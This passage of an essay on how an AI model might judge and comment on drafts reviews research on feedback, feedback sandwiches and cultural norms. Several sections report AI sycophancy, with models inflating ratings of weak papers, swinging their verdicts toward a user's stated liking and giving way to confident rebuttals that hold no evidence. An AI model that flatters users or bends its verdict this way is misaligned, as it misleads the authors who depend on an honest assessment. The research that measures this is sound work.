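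One much smaller model, trained to reason about two answers before choosing between them, scored 81.8 per cent on the English pairs. Ying and colleagues credit the explicit reasoning, but two other models of the same kind scored only 56.8 and 62.5 per cent, and general models that reason at length had no advantage. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to predict these preferences. The general models all date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current ones would do.

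*Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested models' feedback on about 1,300 very short stories. The researchers had deliberately damaged three-quarters of them by swapping two sentences, deleting one, or translating the story into German and back ten times. Models could reply that a story was already perfect. GPT-4 did so in a quarter of its replies, and 60 per cent of the stories it called perfect were damaged. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in only 7 per cent of its replies, but about half of those stories were damaged. Most of the models' suggestions were sound, though they often missed the biggest problem. These models are now old, and a story can survive losing a sentence, so the figures are best read as describing the failure, not as a current error rate.

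Models can also be too harsh. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a model rating plots for logic and originality gave high marks on both to only 3 of the 150 that counted as creative. But models are sometimes right. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports that experts were more likely to prefer the text that a model scored as more novel, with an odds ratio of 1.88. A model's performance seems to depend heavily on the exact question. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), some models failed a basic test of telling a story from a ruined copy of it under one wording of the question but not another.

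A different problem with newer models is that they may favour prose like their own. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), model judges compared sections of published papers with versions written by GPT-5.6 or Opus 4.8, and preferred the model's version in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases. Scoring guides fitted to expert human writing reversed the preference, although these guides may partly measure human style instead of quality. If the same preference extends to fiction, an assistant may mistake what is distinctive in an author's prose for a fault.

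All of this suggests an assistant should trust its observations about a story more than its overall rating, and present the rating as one reader's opinion. Marks out of ten are particularly hard to justify. According to *LLM Judges as Raters*, two models whose essay scores tracked human scores equally well could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging a model's repeated answers made the score more stable, but no more accurate.

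### Leniency towards weak research papers

Academic peer review allows larger comparisons, because thousands of papers already have human reviews. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compares human and wholly AI-generated reviews of 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The AI reviews gave substantially higher ratings. The gap was widest for the weakest papers, some of which the models would have accepted and people would have rejected. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini, reviewing 1,441 papers from two earlier conferences, also inflated its ratings of weaker papers, while its ratings of stronger papers were closer to human ones.

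Even a fair reviewer might seem lenient towards the lowest-rated papers. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* gives an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies of manuscript review, which means human reviewers agree poorly. Some of the lowest-rated papers therefore got low ratings by chance, and a second reader would tend to rate those higher. But a second reader should also tend to rate the top-rated papers lower, for the same reason, so chance can't explain ratings that are higher overall.

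The ratings may also carry little information. *Prestige over merit* (2025) summarises an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which the ratings in wholly AI-generated reviews were too close together to separate good papers from bad. This most misleads people with the weakest drafts, who also have the most to gain from an accurate verdict.

Leniency varies a lot between models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* counts phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of ICLR papers. Such phrases appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama, 21 of 50 by Qwen and 16 of 50 by GPT, compared with 44 of 192 by people. The difference between GPT and the human reviewers could be due to chance.

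Polished wording can also affect the verdict. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a model rephrased parts of human-written papers while keeping their content, and AI reviewers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Clearer prose deserves some credit, but an assistant judging a proposal should check that fluent sentences haven't raised its opinion of the budget.

### Changing only what the user says

Researchers can check whether a verdict depends on the work alone by keeping the work the same and changing what the user says about it. Sharma and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Naveed and Fain ran it on GPT-5.4-mini with the same four personas as in their email experiment. The model gave feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, once after a neutral request and once after the user had added a remark such as "I really like"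 or "I wrote". GPT-4o then judged which feedback was more positive, and repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the remark made no difference, each version should win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties.

| Persona | After "I really like" | After "I wrote" | After "I did not write" | After "I really dislike" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 65.2% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 7.1% |
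| Baseline | 94.7% | 79.5% | 45.6% | 2.2% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 91.6% | 81.1% | 39.1% | 0.8% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 90.4% | 80.8% | 37.6% | 1.1% |

In the baseline condition, with no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini gave more positive feedback when the user said they liked the piece than when they made no such remark in 94.7 per cent of non-tied comparisons. When the user said they had written the piece, the figure was 79.5 per cent.

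The test measures how positive the feedback is, so it doesn't separate the verdict from the wording. Feedback that opens more warmly but lists the same faults would count as more positive, so some of the 79.5 per cent may be harmless. The 94.7 per cent is harder to excuse, because a user's fondness for a mathematical argument doesn't affect whether it is valid.

Telling the model to put accuracy first and skip unnecessary praise helped a good deal, but even the objective persona's feedback shifted towards the user's opinion. The instruction also did little to stop the model from echoing a user's negativity. After "I really dislike", the objective persona's feedback was less positive in about 93 per cent of comparisons. An instruction against flattery evidently doesn't guarantee an independent verdict. If a user says they hate their own story, the assistant should still tell them that the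 dialogue is good, if it is.

### When the author disagrees

An author who disputes a verdict may be right. To decide, the assistant can ask how likely the author would be to give this reply if the verdict were correct, and how likely if it were wrong. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a revision:

new odds = old odds × P(reply, if the verdict is right) / P(reply, if the verdict is wrong)

Suppose the assistant is 80 per cent sure that the story's ending will disappoint the magazine's readers. If the author says "I'm certain it works", its confidence should hardly change, because an author who is attached to an ending would probably say so whether or not it worked. If the author adds that friends in a writing group liked it, confidence should fall to about 76 per cent. This assumes that friends, being kind, might say they liked 70 per cent of bad endings and 90 per cent of good ones.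 If instead an editor at the magazine has approved the ending, and would approve 20 per cent of bad endings and 80 per cent of good ones, confidence should fall from 80 to 50 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an assistant can take an opinion seriously without adopting it.

A stated intention or a different audience changes the standard. If the author explains that the story is for children, the assistant has to judge it again by that standard, and can't carry over its confidence in the earlier verdict. The explanation may be an excuse, but the assistant can usually accept it and check whether the text achieves the stated aim, since the magazine's readers will have only the text.

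*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to tell justified revision from sycophancy. Models estimated probabilities with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a named third party, and with the same opinion from the user. A reasonable judge might give some weight to anyone's opinion, so the paper counts as sycophancy only the extra shift that occurs when the opinion comes from the user rather than the third party.

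Atwell and colleagues found an extra shift in all six models in their main results, but its size varied widely. For GPT-4o-mini, the average shift would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 58 when a third party held the opinion and to 60 when the user did. Without the third party for comparison, all ten points would have looked like sycophancy. For the smallest Llama model, a third party's opinion made almost no difference, while the user's would raise 50 per cent to about 76. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that the method may understate sycophancy, since a user who quotes only one outside opinion may be hinting at their own.

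They also checked whether each model's answers were consistent with Bayes' rule, given the other probabilities it had stated. Sycophancy generally increased the error when a model gave new evidence too much weight, and reduced it when the model gave evidence too little. So an assistant that is too slow to change its answer can get closer to the right one by yielding to a user, even without a good reason to yield.

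Other tests apply pressure over several turns. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Naveed and Fain had the model answer these questions, then had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. The objective persona finished with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 59.6 for the baseline, 44.7 for the soft-sycophantic persona and 8.7 for the hard-sycophantic one. All four scored between 53 and 55 per cent on a separate test of general knowledge without pressure, so the instructions had not simply made some personas less knowledgeable.

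The objective persona's instructions included the rule that when a user repeats a claim more forcefully, "that is not new evidence". By the second turn, the model with this persona had still changed its answer on about 29 per cent of questions, compared with 86 per cent for the hard-sycophantic persona. Some of its changes must have been harmless or temporary, given how many answers were correct at the end.

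AI tutors fail in similar ways. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 each gave in to a student's mistaken view in about 14 per cent of cases after the student pressed them. But a model is sometimes right to change its answer. *FIGS* (2026) re-examines a widely used pressure test and finds that its rules class a model as sycophantic even when the model corrects a wrong answer.

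The questions in TruthfulQA are factual and have correct answers, unlike the question of whether a story's opening drags. The tasks in BASIL are somewhat closer to criticism, since they involve forecasting how conversations will end and judging whether actions are moral or culturally acceptable, but they don't include judging anyone's work.

*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how pressure affects judgements of work. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 ICLR papers, a quarter of which had been rejected, and then answered the criticisms with confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence. Average scores rose by 0.42 points out of 10 for Gemini and 0.65 for GPT. More than four-fifths of the papers scored higher and none scored lower, so random variation can't explain the rise. The experiment didn't include rebuttals with evidence, so it can't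 show whether the models would have told the two kinds apart.

Human reviewers also change their minds, though apparently less readily. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) finds that the overall score changed in 29.7 per cent of reviews after the authors responded, most often by half a point. These were real responses, and many presumably contained good arguments. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that clarifications backed by evidence were more likely than vague defences to raise a score. It also finds that the other reviewers' scores strongly predicted changes, so social influence affects human reviewers too.

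Suppose the story's author replies, "This is for the magazine's special issue on luck. The letter is supposed to turn up for no reason." The assistant should revise its verdict, because the author has stated an intention and given a new fact about the audience. The coincidence is no longer a fault in itself. On rereading, though, the assistant notices that the last paragraph presents the letter as something the sisters have earned by forgiving each other, which works against a story about luck. This fault is smaller, and the author could fix it in a few sentences. The assistant should keep its criticism of the opening, because nothing in the reply affects it.

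The proposal's author replies, "The total is right. I've been preparing budgets for fifteen years." Experience makes errors less common, so the assistant should add up the items again in case the mistake is its own. The sum comes out the same, so the verdict stands. The assistant could answer, "I've added them again and still get 46,000. If another source is paying for part of this, a note about it would explain the difference."

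## Choosing which strengths and faults to report

An assistant that has judged a draft usually has more comments than the author can use. A careful reading of the story might produce thirty, on anything from the ending to a stray comma, and the author has only a week. Most of the evidence about which comments are worth making comes from feedback between people, often in classrooms.

### Attention to the task or to oneself

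Kluger and DeNisi found that about a third of feedback effects were negative. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), they explain this with a theory about attention. Feedback can direct people's attention to the details of a task, to their motivation for doing it, or to themselves, and it tends to help less as attention moves towards the self. If the assistant points out that the letter turns up by chance, the author will probably think about the letter. If it says that a serious writer wouldn't end a story this way, the author may wonder whether they are a serious writer. Praise such as "You're a born storyteller" carries a similar risk. Kluger and DeNisi call their theory preliminary and note that the results also depend on features of the task that researchers did not yet understand well.

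Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 994 effects from 435 studies of feedback in education. Most of the effects compare students who received feedback with students who did not:

d = (average with feedback − average without feedback) / standard deviation

The average effect was 0.55, which means that about 70 per cent of students with feedback did better than the average student without it. Seventeen per cent of the effects were negative. Some of the positive ones were hard to believe, including a figure of almost 12 standard deviations from a review of music as a reward for learning. Without the 35 most extreme values, the average fell to 0.48. It also varied a great deal with the kind of feedback:

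| Kind of feedback | What the student receives | Number of effects | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | A pleasant or unpleasant consequence, with very little information | 39 | 0.24 |
| Corrective | Whether the work is right, and usually the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 |
| High-information | Correction, plus help with managing one's own attention, emotions or motivation | 42 | 0.99 |

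The order of the rows is easier to trust than the size of the gaps. The figures for the three kinds of feedback come from different studies, with different students and tasks. Journal articles also reported larger effects than dissertations (0.49 against 0.36), probably because disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal.

Other reviews support the general pattern. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, Brummer, de Boer and colleagues (2024) found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 digital feedback interventions. The focus of the feedback partly explained why some interventions worked better than others. Meyer, Köller and colleagues (2026), reporting on a symposium of 50 researchers in *The Future of Feedback*, note that explanations, hints and worked examples help learners more than only telling them whether they were right. Some participants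 warned, however, that many of the underlying studies may be too small to support firm conclusions.

This is a reason for someone commenting on a draft to explain a few points rather than give a long list of ratings. An author learns little more from "The ending is weak" than from a low mark. From "The letter turns up by luck, so neither sister has to do anything to end the quarrel", the author learns what is wrong and gets an idea of where to look for a fix.

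### Praise for the person and praise for the work

*Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism* (Kamins and Dweck, 1999) tested how feedback about the self affects kindergarten children. In the first of two experiments, 67 children used dolls to act out four small failures, such as stacking blocks in a crooked pile. A teacher doll then criticised the child ("I'm very disappointed in you"), the result ("That's not the right way to do it") or the method ("Maybe you could think of another way to do it"). In a final scene, each child's doll built a Lego house with no windows, and the teacher doll pointed out the mistake but added no criticism.

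Children who heard criticism of the person responded more helplessly to this last setback than children who heard criticism of the method. The difference appeared on every measure, including their opinion of themselves, their mood and their willingness to persist. But "I'm very disappointed in you" is also harsher than a suggestion, and that alone could explain the result. Kamins and Dweck therefore ran a second experiment, in which 64 children acted out successes and heard praise. Children who heard praise for the person also responded more helplessly to the next setback than children who heard praise for the method.

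Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck reported a similar pattern in 1998 among older children praised for intelligence or for effort. Two decades later, Yue Li and Timothy Bates repeated the test with Chinese schoolchildren and found little sign of the pattern. The effect may be smaller than people commonly believe, or it may depend on the setting. None of these experiments shows how an adult writer would respond to a compliment.

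Meyer and colleagues describe the evidence on praise as mixed. Praise can strengthen motivation when it recognises something the learner controls, such as effort or strategy, or marks progress. It can reduce engagement when it implies that the learner has already reached the goal. Telling the story's author that it is "almost ready" would be a poor choice because it is untrue and could make the author less engaged.

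Praising effort is harder for an assistant than for a teacher, because the assistant usually sees only the text and can't tell how many drafts it took. But it can praise a choice that is visible on the page, such as using an argument over a dog to reveal the death of a character's mother. This tells the author which passage to keep when revising, which is useful even to someone who doesn't need encouragement.

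### The feedback sandwich

Managers and teachers are often told to put criticism between two pieces of praise. Supporters of this "feedback sandwich" say it makes criticism easier to accept. Critics reply that the praise obscures the fault, or that people learn the pattern and ignore the opening compliment while they wait for the bad news. The method also affects which points an assistant selects, because it requires two compliments even when only one is deserved.

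Henley and DiGennaro Reed (2015), in *Should You Order the Feedback Sandwich?*, compared different orders of praise and correction with eight undergraduates, who did office tasks such as folding brochures and filing timesheets in five-minute sessions. Each student did four tasks. On three, they heard a specific compliment, a general compliment and a correction, in a different order for each task. On the fourth, they got no feedback. Half the students heard the comments straight after a session and half just before the next session of the same task. The table shows the average change in their speed compared with before any feedback.

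| Order | Comments after the session | Comments before the next session |
|---|---|---|
| Correction, praise, praise | +3.4% | −1.9% |
| Praise, correction, praise (the sandwich) | −1.1% | −9.4% |
| Praise, praise, correction | −14.2% | −19.8% |
| No comments | −17.8% | +6.8% |

The sandwich did not have the best average in either group, but each group had only four students, so the averages are very uncertain. Every option in the table, including silence, worked best for at least one student. The comments were about accuracy, but the experiment measured speed, so a student who slowed down to file more carefully would have counted as doing worse. One student sometimes stopped filing and alphabetised the folders instead. The experiment is a reason to doubt strong claims for the sandwich, but it can't show that another order is better.

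People seem to believe in the feedback sandwich more than its results justify. Third-year medical students who exchanged written feedback on patient notes thought that sandwiches improved later work, but two studies, with 20 and 350 students, found no evidence that they did. *Sandwich a Side of Motivation* reports that, in the wider research, people find the sandwich useful but it may not change what they do next. Similarly, the AI-written summaries raised applicants' opinions of their cover letters without detectably improving the letters.

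An assistant can still begin with a strength when that is the natural place to start, but it shouldn't look for a second strength just to end on one.

### High standards and reassurance

Another kind of reassurance may affect what people do as well as how they feel. In experiments that David Yeager and colleagues published in 2014, American seventh-graders received critical comments from their teachers on an essay, with a short note. Some notes said that the teacher had high expectations and knew the student could meet them. The others said only that the comments were there to give the student feedback. In the first experiment, about 70 per cent of Black students who got the encouraging note handed in a revision, compared with 17 per cent of those who got the plain one. The difference was smaller among white students.

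Psychologists call this approach wise feedback. The idea is that students who have reason to distrust a school may take criticism as a sign of prejudice, and the note gives them another explanation. The first experiment had only 44 students, so the true effect could be much smaller than reported.

An assistant has less to offer than those teachers, who knew their students. If it tells every user that it knows they can meet a high standard, it claims knowledge it doesn't have, and the reassurance becomes flattery. It can instead point to evidence in the draft: "In the quarrel over the dog, the sisters drive everything that happens. The ending needs that too." This holds the draft to the magazine's standard and gives the author a reason to think they can meet it. Whether it would work as well as a teacher's note is an open question.

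### Criticism and creativity

People who feel criticised may take fewer risks in creative work, so it may matter whether criticism is aimed at the work or the person. In *The effect of negative feedback hierarchy on creativity*, Liu, Zhao and Pang ran three experiments with 264 university students in all. One measure was the Alternative Uses Task, which asks people to think of unusual uses for an ordinary object. Students whose work was criticised came up with more ideas, and more original ones, than students who were criticised personally. Their mood also suffered less, and they changed their approach more.

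The change of approach seems to have mattered most. In the statistical analysis, it accounted for the whole link between the type of criticism and creativity, while positive mood accounted for only part. In the third experiment, all 97 students received personal criticism and then help in dealing with it. On realistic problems, students helped to change their strategy improved more in the number of ideas they produced than students helped to see the criticism differently. Students who had both kinds of help did best.

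These findings compare one kind of criticism with another, so they don't show that criticism makes people more creative than no criticism does. A separate experiment with 308 psychology students suggests that brief feedback may do very little. The students developed ideas for community projects after receiving positive feedback, negative feedback or none, and any feedback was either a statement or a question. Neither the tone nor the form made a detectable difference to the quality or elegance of the ideas, and students who received feedback did no better than those who didn't. However, statements led to slightly more original ideas than questions did.

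The two sets of results can both be right, because Liu, Zhao and Pang varied what the criticism was about, while the larger experiment varied whether the comments were favourable and how they were phrased. If a comment gives people nothing to change, its tone may hardly matter. Both studies used short exercises with students, though, and someone who has worked on a story for months may well take criticism of it more personally. An assistant can at least keep its comments to the text and make sure each one suggests a change the author could make.

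### Kind comments and concrete ones

Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026), in *Performance-Feedback*, traced written comments from the critic to the revised draft. They analysed essays that 847 people in Britain wrote in response to the same picture. Ten other people graded each essay from 1 to 5, and the writer received comments from one of them but saw no grades. Most of the critics knew that the writer would read their comments, but 123 wrote theirs in confidence.

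GPT-3.5 then rated the tone of the comments from −1 to +1. The critics softened their comments to writers most when the essays were weakest. For essays graded 1 or 2, the confidential comments averaged about −0.4 and the comments meant for writers about 0. For essays graded 4 or 5, there was no real difference.

The writers seem to have allowed for this. They estimated the average grade their essay would get, both before and after reading the comments. Their second estimates moved towards their critic's grade by about 0.45 points for every point between that grade and their first estimate. One writer expected a 2, but moved to 2.3 after reading comments from a critic who had given a 3. Writers could do this because even the softened comments became warmer as the grades went up. If an assistant praises every draft equally, its users can't infer how good a draft is from its comments, even if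 they are used to allowing for politeness.

In one part of the experiment, 188 writers could spend five minutes revising their essay after reading the comments. The 37 per cent who did so raised their average grade from 3.09 to 3.27, according to new graders, while the grades of unrevised essays barely changed. Among those who revised, writers with more concrete comments improved more, by an extra 0.11 points for each standard deviation of concreteness. Concrete comments did not make people more likely to revise.

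This suggests, but doesn't prove, that concrete advice improves essays. The writers chose whether to revise, and no group revised without feedback. The critics also decided how concrete to be, and may have found it easier to be concrete about essays with an obvious, fixable fault. Still, the result agrees with the meta-analyses, and giving concrete advice takes an assistant no extra effort.

### How many points to report

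Liu, Gallagher and colleagues interviewed ten university writing tutors, then built these ideas into an AI writing tool called Writor (*From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, 2026). Writor asks writers about their task, their readers and what they want to improve, and suggests goals that they can accept or add to. It uses the goals to choose topics, finds the sentences where each topic comes up, and places its criticism next to them. It also attaches praise to particular sentences. It limits its first response to five items and three pieces of praise to avoid overwhelming the writer.

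The tool's designers checked 36 of its compliments and found that 33 were specific to the sentence in question. They also got more specific criticism by asking the model in steps than by asking for everything in one prompt. One writing teacher liked that the tool pointed out what was good about a passage, where other feedback might be just "great job".

Thirty writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers tried Writor. On a five-point scale, they rated its balance of praise and criticism 3.84 on average, its highest score, but its overall helpfulness only 3.00. A couple found some comments too general, while others found some so specific that they would feel pressured to make the change. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues did not test whether Writor improved anyone's writing, and research on feedback sandwiches shows that people can like the balance of feedback even when it doesn't improve their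 work.

There is also no evidence that five is the right number. A limit works only if the assistant treats it as a maximum. One of the tutors complained that ChatGPT always finds something to change, even in a text that needs no more changes. The assistant should report only two faults if only two are worth fixing, and should say so if none are.

Writor is meant to teach, so it avoids giving students text they could copy. That restriction would make little sense for the proposal, whose author wants a correct budget and doesn't need to be led to the arithmetic error with questions.

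### The points for the story and the proposal

An assistant can rank faults by how much they harm the work's purpose, then set aside any that a larger revision would remove or that would take time the author needs for something more important. Suppose the story is still going to a general fiction magazine, and a closer reading of both works has added some smaller points to the earlier list.

| Work | Point | What to do with it | Why |
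|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Luck ends the quarrel | Report as the main fault | The story fails without a better ending, and a new one may change earlier scenes |
| Story | The argument over the dog reveals their mother's death | Report alongside the ending | It shows what to keep and suggests a repair |
| Story | The first 450 words are backstory | Report second | A cut would help, but wouldn't rescue the ending |
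| Story | The dog is Biscuit on page one and Bramble on page four | Mention in one line | It takes seconds to fix, and an editor would notice |
| Story | Several sentences in the opening are clumsy | Leave out for now | The author may be about to cut them |
| Story | "Suddenly" appears six times | Leave out for now | It matters little until the ending works |
| Proposal | The items come to 46,000 and the stated total is 40,000 | Report as the main fault | The funder can't tell how much the project needs |
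| Proposal | Nothing explains the 7,000 for travel | Report second | A funder may ask, and working it out may reveal where the 6,000 went |
| Proposal | The first paragraph makes the aim clear | Mention briefly | The author will know to leave it alone |
| Proposal | A sentence about the organisation's history is too long | Leave out | It is unlikely to affect the decision |

For the story, the assistant could give the main strength and the main fault together: "We learn from the argument over the dog that their mother has died, though neither sister mentions it. But the letter turns up by luck. Could one of them have had it all along, and reveal that by accident while they argue?" The suggestion is concrete enough to use, and the author can reject it and still understand the problem. The assistant can add that it has some smaller comments on the wording, which will be more useful once the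 ending is settled. The author then knows there are more comments and can ask for them.

The list has to include the ending, however short it becomes, because leaving the ending out would change the verdict and not just the wording. Suppose the assistant, wanting to be kind, mentions only the slow opening and the dog's name. Both comments are true, specific and easy to act on. The author spends the week on them and submits a story that is still likely to fail because of its ending. Such a list could mislead the author more than simple praise would, because it seems to come from a thorough reading.

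The assistant should mention the fault even when the deadline is close. A new ending may take more than a week, but the author needs to know about the fault to decide whether to send the story as it is, wait for another issue or try a different magazine. A tight deadline is a reason to leave out everything else. If the proposal is due in ten minutes, the assistant should mention only the total.

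## How feedback norms differ between cultures

The same criticism can mean different things to different people. If an assistant calls a proposal's total "slightly off", one author might look for a rounding error, while another realises that the budget is in trouble. Advice about such differences usually sorts people by country, and much of it comes from business writers. It also tends to merge three questions: how people give criticism, how they prefer to receive it, and what improves their work. The answers can differ even for one person. A manager might soften her criticism of colleagues, want blunt comments on her own reports, and revise best from a detailed list of corrections, whatever its tone.

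### Context and frankness

Comparisons of feedback norms often start with the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between low-context and high-context communication. In low-context communication, people put almost all of their meaning into words, while in high-context communication they leave more unsaid and expect the listener to infer it. Erin Meyer, who teaches at the business school INSEAD, uses this distinction as one of eight scales in her book *The Culture Map*. *What's Your Cultural Profile?*, on Meyer's website, lists the United States, Germany and the Netherlands as low-context and Japan, India and France as high-context. Batista's *Erin Meyer on Culture and Communication* (2015) notes that Meyer considers the United States the most low-context country.

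Meyer has a separate scale, called Evaluating, for how frankly people give negative feedback, and she warns that readers often confuse it with the scale for context. Some of her examples fit together like this:

| | Franker criticism | More diplomatic criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Lower context | Germany, the Netherlands | United States |
| Higher context | France, Spain | Mexico |

In an SHRM interview, *Navigate Cultural Differences to Succeed Across Borders*, Meyer says that the relative position of two cultures is what matters. Americans, for instance, criticise less frankly than the Dutch but more frankly than the British.

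A culture can rank differently on the two scales because people may be explicit about most things but less so when they criticise. A remark about someone's work often threatens their face, which a remark about a deadline rarely does. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Pitfalls of Giving Feedback Across Cultures* describes Americans who value clear, simple messages and like to confirm decisions in writing. In its description, these same Americans might call a presentation excellent overall and then suggest "some small tweaks", when the tweaks are the main point. According to Meyer, the French leave more unsaid in general but criticise more openly and praise less. If she is right, an assistant that relied only on Hall's scale would soften its criticism for French readers when it should be more direct.

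### Words that strengthen and soften

Meyer (2014), in *How To Say “This is Crap” in Different Cultures*, says that people in more direct cultures tend to strengthen criticism with words like "absolutely" and "totally", while people in less direct cultures tend to soften it with words like "kind of", "a little" and "maybe". Linguists call the first kind of word an upgrader and the second a downgrader. Meyer also counts deliberate understatement as a downgrader, such as "We are not quite there yet" for work that is nowhere near finished.

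A speaker can use a downgrader, a word that softens a negative message, without hiding the problem. In *Giving Negative Feedback Across Cultures*, Meyer recalls a British Airways pilot who flew through volcanic ash in 1982 and told his passengers that there was "a small problem in that all four engines have failed". The passengers could ignore the word "small" because he had also told them about the engines.

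Marcus Klopfer, a German finance director, told Meyer that he almost lost his job because he misunderstood his British boss. The boss "suggested that I think about" doing something differently, so Klopfer thought about it and decided not to. The boss then reprimanded him for insubordination. Klopfer had underestimated how serious the criticism was and had not realised that he had to make the change.

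Klopfer now ignores the softeners when he listens to British colleagues and adds them when he criticises their work. He starts with light appreciation, offers "a few small suggestions" and tells people they can take or leave his opinion. He reports that this gets the results he wants, but it could fail with anyone who takes him literally, as he once did with his boss.

The story is one man's recollection, and Meyer doesn't give the boss's side. Rank may explain as much of it as nationality, since plenty of people would treat a boss's suggestion as an instruction wherever they came from. Meyer also reproduces part of an anonymous "Anglo-Dutch Translation Guide" that has circulated online, which includes these phrases:

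| What the British say | What they mean | What the Dutch understand |
|---|---|---|
| "Very interesting" | This doesn't appeal to me | My work has made a good impression |
| "Could you consider some other options?" | This proposal won't do | The decision is still open |
| "Please think about that some more" | Drop this plan | The plan is promising and worth more work |
| "I was a bit disappointed that…" | This has made me angry | The matter is unimportant |

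The guide is closer to a joke than to data, so it can't show how often such misunderstandings happen. But regardless of nationality, most of the phrases in its first column don't specify what is wrong.

Criticism can be so indirect that the listener has to infer it from praise. An INSEAD Knowledge article describes Jethro, a soft-spoken American in Silicon Valley who gave feedback to co-workers in Thailand by video. The human resources department in Bangkok complained that he was bullying his co-workers. According to the article, he should have praised the good parts and left out the bad. For example, if he told a colleague that he had especially liked the examples in last week's presentation, the colleague would understand that this morning's were poor.

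A critic could similarly tell the story's author, "I loved the ending of your last one." This implies criticism of the new ending only if both people know the convention and the critic doesn't praise everything. The Thai department also objected to the American habit of summarising feedback in writing. Softer wording would not have resolved this objection, because the department saw the written summary itself as a sign of distrust.

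Copying a more direct culture can also go badly. Kwang Young-Su, a Korean manager in the Netherlands, was shocked at how bluntly his Dutch colleagues criticised people, and a Korean friend advised him to be just as blunt. His colleagues later complained that he seemed so aggressive and angry that they could hardly work with him. Meyer concludes that people should not try to imitate cultures more direct than their own. The anecdote also shows a limit of her scale, because Kwang could know that the Dutch are direct without knowing which blunt remarks they would accept.

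### Where the country placements come from

Meyer discloses little about the evidence for where she places countries on her scales. In *Eight-scale Tool for Mapping Cultural Differences*, she says that she built the scales on decades of academic research, added her own work, and then interviewed "thousands of executives who have confirmed or corrected my findings". *What's Your Cultural Profile?* says only that the country positions come from research by her and other experts. A comparison of Israel and Russia in Harvard Business Review draws on surveys and interviews of managers from both countries.

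These descriptions don't give the number of people interviewed in each country, the questions, or the scores behind each position. Meyer's context scale comes from Hall, and her scale for deference to authority draws on about 100,000 surveys that Geert Hofstede conducted at IBM in the 1970s and on GLOBE, a study of leadership in 62 societies. Meyer names no comparable source for the feedback scale.

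Asking executives to confirm a finding is also a weak test. An executive who has often heard that the French are blunt may agree because of the stereotype and remember the French colleagues who fit it. The interviews could still have corrected some mistakes, since people who work across borders notice things that a questionnaire misses. The placements are best treated as informed impressions of how executives behave at work, which may not apply to novelists or students.

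Even the examples are fairly loose. In one article, Meyer writes that the Chinese manager learns never to criticise a colleague openly or in front of others. In another, she says almost word for word the same about the Thai manager. Both may be true, but research on Chinese people's willingness to criticise gives a more complicated picture.

### How willing people are to criticise

Zhu (2023), in *Cross-cultural differences in giving critical feedback*, surveyed 200 people in the United States and 184 in China, each in their own country's language. Participants thought of a friend who lacked some skill and described a shortcoming they had never mentioned to them. They then predicted what would happen if they mentioned it and rated how willing they were to do so.

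| Average answer | United States | China | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to give the feedback (1 to 8) | 4.28 | 4.65 | Narrowly not (p = 0.056) |
| The feedback would help (1 to 7) | 3.78 | 4.44 | Yes |
| It would hurt the friend's feelings (1 to 7) | 4.69 | 4.35 | Yes |
| It would make me look bad (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.18 | Yes |
| It would damage the friendship (1 to 7) | 3.93 | 3.92 | No |

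The Chinese respondents were slightly more willing to give the feedback, though chance could explain the difference. They also expected it to do more good, and this difference was clearer. Statistically, this expectation accounted for about 0.31 of the 0.37-point gap in willingness. But Zhu measured everything in one sitting, so people who had already decided to speak up may have then convinced themselves that it would help.

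Zhu had predicted that people in China would be more willing to criticise, based on a theory called responsibilism. According to this theory, many Chinese people feel a strong duty towards those close to them, and so may be frank when they think it will help. A more familiar theory predicts the opposite, because people who value group harmony would avoid criticism that might disturb it. The survey gives some support to responsibilism, and the Chinese respondents' answers about damage to the friendship gave no sign that they were more worried about harmony.

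However, the theory concerns close relationships and might not apply to a stranger's manuscript. The samples also differed in gender as well as nationality, as women made up 75 per cent of the Chinese respondents and 42 per cent of the Americans.

Willingness to criticise is also different from directness, since someone can be determined to tell a friend about a fault and still do it with a hint. Zhu's result is therefore compatible with Meyer's claim about Chinese managers, which concerns criticising colleagues in front of others. An assistant would not learn from either finding how a Chinese author wants to hear about the coincidence.

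People often don't give feedback the way they say they would. INSEAD Knowledge describes an exercise in which more than 3,000 executives imagined that a colleague had made mistakes in a sales presentation. Ninety per cent said they would give clear feedback immediately, and the figure was similar across cultural backgrounds. Most then admitted that their teammates probably wouldn't. Executives from different countries may behave alike, but it is more likely that nearly everyone gives the admirable answer. Zhu's respondents had a real friend in mind, which may make their answers more reliable.

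### How people take criticism and praise

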